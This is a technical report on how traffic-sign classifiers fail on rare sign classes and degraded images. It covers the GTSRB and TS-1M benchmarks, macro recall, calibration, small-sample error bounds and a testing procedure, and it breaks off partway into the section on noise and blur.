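# Rare failures of traffic-sign classifiers: uncommon signs and heavily degraded images

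## What a traffic-sign classifier does and what average accuracy leaves out

Traffic-sign recognition means finding and naming the road signs in a vehicle's camera images. The first cars with this feature went on sale around 2008 and identified only speed limits. Driver-assistance systems use it to display the current speed limit or warn the driver, and automated vehicles need it for many more kinds of sign. Neural networks, functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers fitted to labelled examples, now do most of this work. On the best-known test, the good ones correctly name the sign in about 99 of 100 images.

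A detector searches each camera frame for signs and puts a box around each one it finds. Software crops the image to each box and scales the crop to a fixed size, because a typical network accepts only one size. The traffic-sign classifier then takes the crop and returns one of a fixed list of sign classes. If the detector misses a stop sign, the classifier has nothing to classify. This report covers errors in the classification step, where the crop exists but the classifier assigns it the wrong class. Published accuracy figures often cover only this step too. *Equirectangular Image Data Detection, Segmentation and Classification of Varying Sized Traffic Signs* reports a better than 95% chance of the right class, but only for signs that the detector has already found.

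A small network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works in a typical way. Its input is an image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Two layers of learned filters, 16 in the first and 32 in the second, respond to local patterns such as edges. After each layer, the network averages the layer's output over two-by-two blocks. A layer of 128 units then combines the remaining 2,048 numbers, and a final layer produces 43 scores, one for each sign class.

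The scores can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The network returns the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose "speed limit 80" scores 5, "speed limit 60" scores 3, "speed limit 30" scores 1, and every other class scores far below zero. The three exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network returns "speed limit 80" with confidence 0.867.

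Softmax divides a total probability of one among the classes the network can return. If the crop shows a type of sign outside those classes, the network still returns one of them, because it has no "none of these" option unless the designer adds one.

### The German benchmark

The best-known test is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which dates from a 2011 contest and is still used by researchers. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes it in detail. The 43-score network above is built for GTSRB.

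The team recorded about ten hours of daytime video on different types of German road in March, October and November 2010, so it includes no night driving and nothing from December to February. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs, in 70 classes, in this video. The images of one physical sign, taken as the car drives past it, form a track. Tracks ranged from about 5 to about 250 images, depending largely on the car's speed.

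They then discarded every track with fewer than 30 images, followed by every class with fewer than nine tracks. They kept 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes, showing 1,728 physical signs at 30 images each.

Fixing the number of images per track was sensible, because cars pass stop signs slowly and hundreds of nearly identical frames of signs like these would have outnumbered the rest. But the rule about classes removed 27 of the 70 classes, the ones for which the camera car had collected the fewest usable tracks. This matters for studying rare failures because the rarest signs were excluded before anybody tested a classifier. For a network trained on GTSRB, those 27 types are unlisted signs, although they stand beside German roads.

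The benchmark is also unlikely to include any sign that was in view for less than 1.2 seconds, the time the camera needed to record the required 30 images at 25 frames per second.

Sign datasets commonly set a minimum number of images per class, because a class with only a handful is hard to train on and even harder to score. The computer-vision group ViCoS required at least 20 instances per category in its 200-category sign dataset, and left signs smaller than 30 pixels out of both training and evaluation. By contrast, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) merges many public sources into TS-1M, which has over a million images in 454 classes, and sets aside separate tests for rare classes and very small crops. It does so partly because high accuracy on a benchmark does not necessarily carry over to real driving.

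GTSRB has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. The split was random within each class, except that all images of the same physical sign were kept in the same set, so a network can't score well by memorising particular signs. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *gtsrb dataset* page adds that each physical sign occurs only once in the data.

The test set is therefore much smaller than it looks. At 30 images per sign, its 12,630 images show 421 physical signs, and *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* counts 419 test sequences. The 30 images of one sign share its stickers, lighting and surroundings, so they are far from 30 independent trials. This matters most for the smallest classes. *A lightweight network architecture for traffic sign recognition* gives a range of 210 to 2,250 images per class, which fits the training set. The smallest classes have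 another 60 images in the test set, for a total of 270 images of nine physical signs, only two of which are in the test set.

### What people and networks misread

The contest ranked entries by accuracy, the share of all test images classified correctly. The winner, which averaged the predictions of a committee of convolutional networks, scored 99.46%.

Stallkamp and colleagues also tested people. They divided the test images among 32 volunteers, who together scored 98.84%. They then chose the best of eight candidates on a trial set of 500 images, and that person classified the whole test set over several sessions, scoring 99.22%. The current leader on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's public *Results* page is a network with three spatial transformers (layers that learn to shift, turn and rescale the image before classifying it), at 99.71%. The volunteers misread about 147 images, the best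 individual about 99, the committee about 68 and the leading network about 37.

Ciresan et al. (2012), the winning team, wrote in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that their committee of networks beat humans "by a factor of two". That is right for the average volunteer, who made 1.16% errors to the committee's 0.54%, but against the best individual the factor is about 1.4. Stallkamp and colleagues found even this smaller gap statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats images as independent, and the gap is about 30 images, as many as one track contains. A careful reader might not put much weight on this result, especially since a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors.

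In that track the committee misread about half the images, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre of the sign had mostly vanished. Its other errors included signs behind reflections or graffiti, and two crops where an inaccurate label had left the sign off centre. People read all of these easily. More than 70% of the best individual's errors were on speed-limit signs, especially in low-resolution images where the digits blur together, and most of the rest were on triangular danger signs with similar pictograms. Some human errors in the contest's first round were slips. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues mention in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that the software moved to the next image after every click, so a double-click could register a wrong answer.

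Image size also affected people and algorithms differently. The best individual made no errors on images larger than 45 pixels. The algorithms did worse again on the largest images, possibly because a nearby sign moves quickly across the frame and blurs.

The scores by group of signs, in percent, vary much more than the totals:

| Sign group | Committee | Best individual | Average person | Multi-scale network | Random forests |
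|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 | 98.61 | 95.95 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.13 |
| End of restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 | 94.44 | 87.50 |
| Mandatory | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 | 97.18 | 99.27 |
| Danger | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 | 98.03 | 92.08 |
| Unique shapes | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.63 | 98.73 |
| All images | 99.46 | 99.22 | 98.84 | 98.31 | 96.14 |

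The multi-scale network is another contest entry. Random forests, an older method that takes a vote among many decision trees, classified 96% of all images correctly but misclassified one in eight of the signs that end a restriction.

Small networks built for cheap hardware fail on similar images. Wong, Shafiee and St. Jules (2018) reached 98.9% accuracy with *MicronNet*, which has about 510,000 parameters. The misread images they chose to show have heavy motion blur, partial occlusion or poor light.

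### Accuracy, macro recall and calibration

The recall of a class is the share of its images that the network classifies correctly. Write $r_k$ for the recall of class $k$, $n_k$ for its number of test images and $N$ for the size of the test set. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, r_k \qquad\qquad \text{macro recall} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

Accuracy and macro recall are both averages of the per-class recalls. Accuracy weights each class by its number of images, while macro recall weights all classes equally.

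A classifier with 98.7% accuracy on the 12,630 test images makes about 164 errors. If it always misreads one class with 60 test images, those errors lower accuracy by 0.48 percentage points (60/12,630) but macro recall by 2.3 points (1/43). Two such classes would account for only 120 of the 164 errors, so a network can score 98.7% without ever recognising two of its 43 sign types.

Stallkamp and colleagues knew about the imbalance but counted all errors alike because "every sign is equally important independent of variable frequencies of appearance". That is reasonable for individual signs, but it weights classes unequally, so a class with 750 test images counts 12.5 times as much as one with 60. They helpfully published the scores by group alongside the total.

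Real classifiers show a milder version of the worked example. In *RoadSignsClassification*, the programmer tronik27 (2021) posted per-class results for a GTSRB network with 98.8% accuracy. Its macro recall, the average across the 43 classes, is about 98.0%, but its recall for "end of speed limit 80" is only 82%. That class makes up 1.2% of the test images and accounts for roughly 17% of the errors. This is one hobby project, so the exact figures matter little. But its three weakest classes all mark the end of a restriction, and the random forests and the multi-scale network also did worst on that group.

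Rarity alone may not explain this, since six classes in tronik27's table have only 60 test images each, and the network classified five of them perfectly or nearly so. The signs that end a restriction also resemble one another, yet the committee's results on them were not particularly poor. A recall computed from two physical signs is also a very rough estimate, whether it is 85% or 100%. This makes macro recall less reliable, because it weights two-sign classes the same as classes with 25 signs. Neither average accounts for consequences, so a misread stop sign counts the same as a misread "end of no passing".

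Confidence might seem to offer a way out, if the network returned low confidence whenever it was about to be wrong. How far this holds is a matter of calibration, the closeness of confidence to the share of answers that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

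where $\hat{Y}$ is the returned class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. With a finite test set one sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

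Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ the number in all.

Expected calibration error is an average, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose the classifier with 164 errors puts 12,000 answers in the top confidence bin, with average confidence 0.995 and 24 errors, for an accuracy of 0.998. The other 630 answers fall in the next bin, with average confidence 0.88 and 140 errors, for an accuracy of 0.778. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.003 in the top bin and 0.102 in the next, and the expected calibration error is about 0.008. That looks excellent, but confidence is about ten points too high in the bin that contains most of the errors. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.102 in this example.

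*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the large image networks of its time were overconfident. On a general dataset of 100 object classes, a 110-layer network had average confidence well above its accuracy, whereas an older 5-layer network was close to calibrated. The paper explained that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the training loss by raising the network's confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other researchers corroborated some of these findings. The calibration of a given sign classifier still has to be measured, preferably with a separate measurement on difficult images.

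### Rare signs and noisy images

*Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) groups traffic-sign images by whether the sign is common or rare and whether the image is clear or noisy. Common signs in clear images make up most of what a vehicle's camera records, and a trained classifier identifies nearly all of them correctly. The authors expect failures on signs with few training images, even when the view is clear, and on common signs under very heavy noise. A rare sign in a very noisy image combines both problems.

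Their measure is the failure rate, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution is misclassified. It splits neatly over the four cases, since each contributes its share of the images times its own chance of a misreading. The following numbers are invented, but they show how a classifier with 99% accuracy could be built up:

| Case | Share of images | Chance of misreading | Contribution to failure rate |
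|---|---|---|---|
| Common sign, clear image | 95.0% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Common sign, noisy image | 3.0% | 15% | 0.450% |
| Rare sign, clear image | 1.9% | 20% | 0.380% |
| Rare sign, noisy image | 0.1% | 60% | 0.060% |
| All images | 100% | | 0.985% |

Images of rare signs and the most degraded images make up 5% of the total but account for 90% of this classifier's errors. On a test set without them, its accuracy would be 99.9%.

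Arief and colleagues argue that such failures could cause safety problems in deployment even though they are unlikely. They compare them to fatal cases on US roads, which are taken seriously even though they occur at a rate of only 1.26 per 100 million miles. Cars also pass even rare signs often when there are many cars on the road. The GTSRB team labelled 2,416 signs from ten hours of driving, or about 240 an hour. At that rate, a thousand cars would pass about 240,000 signs in an hour, including about 24 of a type that makes up one sign in 10,000.

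Still, the picture is an illustration, not a measurement, and both of its axes need careful reading. "Rare" in their caption means rare in the training data, which depends on where the images were collected. A sign can be scarce in a German dataset and common in another country. "Noisy" covers a wide range of degraded images, meaning images unintentionally damaged by blur, weather, dirt, low resolution or a camera fault, but their own experiment, which estimates a failure rate for MicronNet, uses only random noise added to the pixels. Showing that a misread image leads to a dangerous situation also takes a separate argument, because a vehicle takes many images of the same sign as it approaches and may classify most of them correctly.

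## Testing rare sign classes

A rare class is a type of sign with few images in the training data. Training lowers the scores of rare classes, so a rare sign needs stronger evidence to be recognized. This is sometimes the right response to rarity. The few training images also show only some of the ways a sign can look. This is always a weakness, because the network may fail on a rare sign that is older, dirtier or more tilted than its training examples.

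### How training lowers a rare class's score

Training software feeds labelled images to the network and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce a loss. The usual loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to the score $z_k$ of any class $k$. The term $-z_y$ contributes $-1$ if $k$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. So

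$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

where the label $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss. An image of class $k$ therefore pushes $z_k$ up in proportion to $1 - p_k$, and an image of any other class pushes it down in proportion to $p_k$.

Suppose an untrained network gives each of the 43 GTSRB classes a probability of 1/43. Each of the smallest classes has 210 of the 39,209 training images. Those images raise the class's score by a total of 205 units (210 × 42/43), while the other 38,999 images lower it by 907 (38,999/43), for a net decrease of 702. For the largest class, with 2,250 images, the same calculation gives a net increase of 1,338.

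These totals act on the class's bias, a constant that the final layer adds to the class's score. The bias settles when the upward and downward pushes cancel, at which point the network's average probability for the class over all training images equals the class's share of those images. That share is 0.54% for the smallest GTSRB classes. The network has by then learned how common each sign is, as well as what it looks like.

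The rest of the score is a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. The gradient for those weights is $(p_k - t_k)$ times the image's features, so an image of another class reduces the weights on the features it contains. A clear stop sign soon gets a probability near zero for "end of speed limit 80" and then has almost no effect on that class's weights. A washed-out speed-limit sign may keep a probability well above zero, and lookalikes of this kind cause most of the reduction in the weights late in training. If a rare class has many lookalikes, the features they share end up lowering its score.

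Stallkamp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on GTSRB as a baseline, and it reached 95.7% accuracy. It could tell round signs from triangular ones but often misread other round signs as speed limits. They attribute these errors to imbalance in the data, where a third of all signs are speed limits. That is plausible, but they did not retrain the classifier on balanced data to check. They also report that random forests avoided the problem because each tree trains on a different random sample. This explanation is less convincing, since a large random sample has nearly the same class shares as the full set.

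University of York researchers ran a more direct experiment on handwritten digits. They discarded about 80% of the images of one digit, then trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, and repeated this 30 times for each digit. The network misclassified every digit more often when it was rare, from 1.6 times as often for 0 to 5.1 times as often for 9. Each time, more than a thousand images of the rare digit remained, which is a lot for one class in a sign dataset. The effect may vary because some digits look like digits with the opposite label. A 9 resembles a 4, which is even, while a 0 mostly resembles other even digits.

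### When the common sign is the right answer

Bayes' rule gives the same effect without any reference to training. For a rare sign type $R$, a common type $C$ and an image $x$,

$$\frac{P(R \mid x)}{P(C \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid R)}{P(x \mid C)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(C)}$$

If $C$ outnumbers $R$ by 999 to 1, the last factor is 1/999. The image must then favour the rare sign by more than 999 to 1 for it to be the more probable answer.

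A sharp image passes this test easily, because a clear picture of one sign is almost impossible to get from another, but a blurred image may not. Suppose a blurred image is 100 times as likely to come from the rare sign as from the common one. The odds are then 100 to 999, so the probability of the rare sign is 9.1%. A well-calibrated network returns the common sign and is right ten times out of eleven. When such an image does show the rare sign, it counts as an error on the rare class, but returning the rare sign for all such images would cause ten times as many errors on the common class.

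This behaviour becomes a fault when one mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose that missing the rare sign, such as a height limit before a low bridge, does 50 times as much harm as reporting it falsely. The expected harm of returning the common sign is then 0.091 × 50 = 4.55, against 0.909 for returning the rare one, so the vehicle should act on the rare sign even though it is probably not there. A network that returns its most probable class does not take this difference in harm into account.

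Relying on the training frequencies is also a fault when signs occur at different frequencies on the road. In a mountain district, the sign that made up one training image in 1,000 might make up one in ten. The same blurred image now gives odds of 100 to 9 in favor of that sign, or a probability of 91.7%, but the network still applies the frequencies it learned and returns the wrong sign. Someone who knows the local frequencies can correct for this by adding a constant to each class's score, but this can't make up for a lack of variety in the training images.

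GTSRB barely tests this effect because its creators left out the rarest sign types, and its largest class has only about 11 times as many images as its smallest.

### The rare-class test in TS-1M

TS-1M, a collection that Zhao and colleagues assembled from many countries, has far more sign classes, 454 in all: 111 restrictions, 91 prohibitions, 124 warnings, 127 guidance signs and one class for everything else. The team merged classes with the same meaning but kept signs apart if they differed in a number, a direction or the type of vehicle. They started with about 975,000 cropped images and added about 293,000 copies that they had rotated, brightened, blurred or otherwise altered.

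The test set contains about 18% of the images in each class. The rare-class test uses only classes with fewer than 40 test images, which means fewer than about 177 training images. A second version raises the limit to 50 and gives similar results. These counts include altered copies, so a class with 40 test images probably has only about 31 originals.

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 networks, all of which had already learned from large general image collections before training on signs. The table gives six of them, in percent:

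| Network | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes | Macro recall, all classes | Macro recall, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 83.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 80.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.1 |
| Vision Transformer | 92.4 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3 | 87.8 | 90.9 | 87.1 |
| CLIP | 95.3 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 93.0 |

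ResNet50, a standard convolutional network with 25.6 million parameters, misclassifies 7.4% of all test images and 16.2% of those from rare classes. MobileNetV3 is a tenth of its size and does equally well overall, but it misclassifies 19.1% of the rare-class images. MobileNetV3's small size doesn't fully explain this gap, because ShuffleNetV2 is even smaller and roughly matches ResNet50 on rare classes.

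CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and picks the class name that best matches the image, loses only 2.4 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small drop to the link between images and language, but they warn that CLIP also differs from the other networks in its design and pretraining images. Those images came from the internet and may well have included some of the rare signs.

The drop in accuracy also overstates the effect of rarity, and macro recall gives a fairer comparison. ResNet50 recognises 86.3% of the images in an average class and 83.7% in an average rare class, a difference of 2.6 points. CLIP does better on rare classes than on the average class. Some common classes must therefore be hard for other reasons, such as lookalikes or inconsistent labels, and a tester who looked only at rare classes would miss them.

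### Common signs misread as rare ones

Recall on a rare class reflects the errors in which the network classifies the rare sign as something else. The network can also classify a common sign as the rare one. Precision reflects these errors because it is the share of images assigned to a class that actually show that sign.

Precision on a test set of only rare classes is nearly meaningless because it leaves out the common signs that the network mistakes for rare ones. For example, suppose a network correctly classifies 34 of a rare class's 40 test images, but also assigns that class to one image from another rare class and to 20 images of common signs. Its precision for the class is 34/55, or 62%, on the full test set, but 34/35, or 97%, when the common signs are removed.

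The published figures show the same pattern. ResNet50's average precision is 87.2% on all of TS-1M but 94.6% on the rare-class test, and 18 of the 19 networks score higher on the rare-class test. These higher scores don't mean that the networks' predictions of rare signs are especially trustworthy.

Even the full test set gives too high a figure if rare signs are rarer on the road than in the data. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of class $j$ among the signs a vehicle passes, and $q_{jk}$ the share of class $j$ images that the network calls $k$. Then

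$$\text{precision}_k = \frac{\pi_k\, q_{kk}}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, q_{jk}}$$

Suppose again that a common sign outnumbers a rare one by 999 to 1, and that the network recognises 90% of the rare signs and misreads 0.1% of the common ones as rare. In a million images, it correctly labels 900 signs as rare and mislabels 999 common ones as rare, so its precision on the rare sign is 47%. If a vehicle braked for every sign labelled rare, it would brake by mistake more than half the time.

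### The same physical sign in training and test data

A network trained on some images of a physical sign may recognise others by the sign's sticker, pole or background, yet fail on a different sign of the same class. Rare classes are especially prone to this problem because they contain so few physical signs.

Stallkamp and colleagues noticed this problem in an earlier Spanish study, which had reported 95.5% accuracy on about 36,000 images in 193 classes. Its random split took account only of classes, so the training and test images may not have been independent. GTSRB avoids this by keeping each track in a single set, but users can easily undo that protection. The Institut für Neuroinformatik supplies the training images sorted by track, with 30 images per track, and anyone who sets aside a random fifth of them for validation will almost certainly put images from every track in both the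 training and validation sets.

In TS-1M, Zhao and colleagues kept each original image together with its altered copies, but they describe no step that does the same for different images of one physical sign. Their sources include GTSRB, which has 30 images per sign, and RTSD, a Russian collection taken from video. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues report in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* that RTSD's 104,358 sign images show only 15,630 physical signs, or about seven images each. If the split was random, a test image of a sign with seven images had only about one chance in 25,000 of having no other image of that sign in the training set. The Zhao, Qi and colleagues project page, *Diagnostic Benchmark for Traffic Sign Recognition*, mentions removing duplicates, but successive video frames are usually not exact duplicates.

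Other sources are less of a worry. TS-1M also draws on the Mapillary dataset, and Ertler and colleagues chose that dataset's fully annotated images to be far apart so that the same sign would not keep reappearing.

Zhao and colleagues also ran transfer tests that largely avoid the problem. They trained without one source dataset at a time, and without any other images from the same region, then tested on the images they had left out. ResNet50 averaged 89.0% on these tests, compared with 92.6% on the ordinary test. The 3.6-point gap reflects both unfamiliar countries and any advantage from repeated signs, so it is only a rough guide to the size of that advantage. The transfer results also combine all classes, so the rare-class scores are best read as too high by an unknown amount.

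### How little a small class can prove

Suppose a network reads all 40 test images of a rare class correctly. If its true error rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-p)^{40}$. The largest $p$ that still leaves at least a 5% chance is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} = 7.2\%$$

If a classifier reads all 40 test images of a sign correctly, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 7.2%, or one misreading in every 14 images. For $n$ images without an error, this limit is approximately $3/n$, which gives 7.5% here.

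If the network makes $x$ errors in $n$ trials, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Six errors in 40, for example, are an observed error rate of 15% with an upper limit of 27.5%. For none or one, the limits are:

| Independent test signs | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% | 97.5% |
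| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The row for two signs applies to the smallest GTSRB classes, which each have 60 test images of only two physical signs. The network in tronik27's hobby project classified all 60 images of the 20 km/h limit correctly, according to results reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The upper bound on its error rate for that class is 4.9% if the images are treated as 60 independent trials, but 77.6% if they are treated as two.

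The truth lies between these figures and depends on how strongly errors cluster. If each sign has $m$ images and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on images of the same sign, then $n$ images are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 60 images, 30 per sign and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 15 independent images. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about four. Errors on signs do cluster, as the contest winner's did on the overexposed right-of-way sign.

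*Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* (Lu, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of TT100K, a Chinese dataset, has 69 classes with fewer than ten examples each. Some classes occur only in the training set and others only in the test set. Many studies avoid this difficulty by keeping only classes with more than 100 examples, so their results don't measure performance on rare signs.

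Lu and colleagues tested their system on the smallest classes using average precision, a score that covers both finding and naming the signs. Of the 21 scores they list, eight are 100 and three are zero. On one class the older detector YOLOv5 scored 99.5 and their system zero, while on another YOLOv5 scored 1.5 and theirs 100. They conclude that their system is better on rare signs, and over the whole list it probably is. But these classes have so few examples that one sign can move a score by tens of points, so the individual results are very weak evidence.

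Chance also creates apparent differences between classes that the classifier recognizes equally well. If 100 rare classes each had 40 independent test images and a true error rate of 5%, about 13 would show no errors and about five would show error rates of 12.5% or more. An engineer who collected more images only for those five would be responding to random variation.

Pooling the same 100 classes gives 4,000 images, enough to estimate their average error rate to within about 0.7 points. The average can be low even if the network never recognises one of the classes, so it has to be reported alongside the per-class results.

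### Rare variants inside common classes

Class counts alone can't identify every rare case, because a common class can contain rare sign designs. A speed-limit class with thousands of images may include only a few electronic signs with glowing digits on a black background. The same can happen when classes are merged across countries. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, and it could be a small minority among the octagons in a worldwide "stop" class. Recall for that class would be high even if the network misread every triangle.

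The York digit experiment was of this type. Its two classes, odd and even, stayed almost equal in size when one digit became scarce, but errors on that digit still rose.

Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, propose a way to find such variants without knowing in advance what they are. It uses the units in the network's last layer before the scores, each of which is either active or inactive for a given image. First count, for each class $j$, the number $c_{ij}$ of training images that activate unit $i$. A new image that the network assigns to class $j$ then gets the commonality score

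$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, c_{ij}}{\sum_i c_{ij}}$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is 1 if the image activates unit $i$ and 0 if not. Suppose four units were active in 900, 800, 200 and 100 training images of a class, for a total of 2,000. An image that activates the two busiest units scores 0.85, and one that activates only the other two scores 0.15. Low scores mark images unlike most of the class.

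People have to do the remaining steps. They look at a class's 25 lowest-scoring test images beside its 25 highest-scoring ones and describe how the two groups differ. If they find a clear feature, the developers collect more training images that have it, retrain the network and repeat the comparison.

Paterson and colleagues tried this with 20 volunteers in nine groups. For the handwritten digit 4, eight groups noticed that the low-scoring examples had a closed, triangular top. Only 377 of the 5,842 fours in the training data, about 6%, had this shape. In a set of cat and dog photographs, six groups picked out light-coloured cats, which made up under 10% of the cats. A random selection of misread cats did not show this pattern, so someone looking only at errors would probably have missed it.

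Images with low scores were also misclassified more often. The digit network misclassified 0.9% of all test images but 11.2% of the 356 with unusually low scores. The contrast was weaker on the photographs, where the error rate was 10.5% overall and 20.5% for low-scoring images. Adding 705 pictures of white cats to the training data cut total errors from 526 to 484, but errors on cats fell only from 224 to 222. Nearly all the improvement was on dogs, so this is poor evidence that the extra images fixed the original weakness.

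None of these experiments used traffic signs, and the networks were small. The score can also miss strange combinations of units, because it adds up units one by one and gives a perfect 1 to any image that activates all of them. It still seems worth trying on signs as a way to choose images for inspection, since it takes little computation, but a high score would not prove that an image is ordinary.

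### Unlisted signs

A classifier without a class for "other" signs gets every unlisted sign wrong, because the sign's type is not among the classes it can return. The GTSRB list, for example, has speed limits of 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h but not 40, so a network trained on GTSRB will most likely classify a 40 km/h sign as a different speed limit.

Unlisted signs are common. Ertler and colleagues had annotators mark every traffic sign in street images from around the world, and then defined 400 classes. Of the 206,386 signs in their training and validation images, 70,428, or about a third, belong to one of those classes. The rest include direction and information signs that a vehicle could often ignore, and some signs that nobody could identify, so the share of important unlisted signs is certainly smaller. But Ertler and colleagues estimate that there are thousands of possible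 sign types, far more than any current list includes.

If only 2% of the signs on a route are unlisted and the network reads 99% of the others correctly, its real accuracy is 97.0%, and two thirds of its errors are on unlisted signs and would not appear in the benchmark results.

A classifier is also unlikely to recognize a sign whose class is on its list but has no training images, because the gradient from every training image lowers that class's score and none raises it. An "other" class, such as the one in TS-1M, gives the network a correct answer for unlisted signs, but the network learns that answer only from the sign types that developers included. The test set for the "other" class should therefore contain sign types that were absent from its training images.

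### A procedure for testing rare signs

1. **Count physical signs.** For each class, write down how many different signs the training and test sets contain, as well as how many images. Leave altered copies out of both counts. If the data has no track numbers, use locations, times or source videos to work out which images show the same sign.

2. **Split by physical sign.** Put all images of a sign, with their altered copies, on the same side. If a class has too few signs for a useful test, collect more or report that the class is untested.

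3. **Choose the groups before looking at results.** Group classes by their number of training signs, for instance none, 1 to 9, 10 to 99, and 100 or more. Make a second grouping by appearance, such as all speed limits, because Stallkamp and colleagues found that most confusions on speed-limit and danger signs stay within the group.

4. **Run the full test set.** Record how often the network gives each name to each class. From these counts compute recall for every class and macro recall for every group. Compute precision with the best available estimate of how often each sign occurs on the road, and list the common signs that the network mistakes for rare ones.

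5. **Report an upper limit with every error rate.** For a single class, draw one image at random from each physical sign, count the errors and apply the formula for the one-sided 95% limit. For a group, use all the images and resample whole signs with replacement, a few thousand times, to see how much the average varies. Resampling fails when there are no errors or only a few signs, and the formula is then the safer choice. An entry might read "0 errors on 12 signs, upper limit 22%".

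6. **Look inside the large classes.** Compare the images with the lowest and highest commonality scores in each common class. Give any variant that turns up its own line in the results, with its own count of signs and its own upper limit.

7. **Test unlisted signs separately.** Collect types that the network cannot name and tabulate the names it gives them, along with its confidence. Mark the pairs in which the wrong name would change what the vehicle does, such as a 40 km/h limit read as 80.

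## Testing noisy, blurred and weather-damaged images

A classifier trained on thousands of images of a sign can still misread that sign in heavy rain. Degradation removes some of the detail that distinguishes one sign from another, and the type of damage determines which detail is lost first. What the network has to identify also matters, because several well-known tests never require it to read a digit.

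### What each kind of damage removes

Sensor noise, a random error in each pixel, rises sharply in low light and with very short exposures, according to *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), a benchmark for software that tracks motion in video. Large features survive noise well because the errors average out over many pixels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 60 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, averaging over 400 pixels of a sign's background reduces it to about 3, but averaging over the 12 pixels of a short digit stroke reduces it only to about 17.

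Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours when the lens is out of focus or something moves during the exposure. Suppose a speed-limit sign is 20 pixels across and its digits have strokes 2 pixels wide. Blur that averages over 6 pixels across a stroke leaves it with a third of its contrast. The red rim fades too, but its ring shape remains recognisable because it runs all the way around the sign.

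For a car driving straight past a sign, the length of the motion blur relative to the sign's width is roughly

$$\frac{\text{blur}}{\text{sign width}} \approx \frac{v\,t\,y}{D\,r}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ the exposure time, $y$ the sideways distance to the sign, $D$ the sign's width and $r$ its distance from the camera. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a 0.6-metre sign standing 5 metres to the side, the blur is 3.5% of the sign's width at 60 metres, 10% at 20 metres and 21% at 10 metres. These figures fit the GTSRB contest algorithms' poorer results on the largest images. At dusk the camera might expose for 30 milliseconds, which would triple all three figures.

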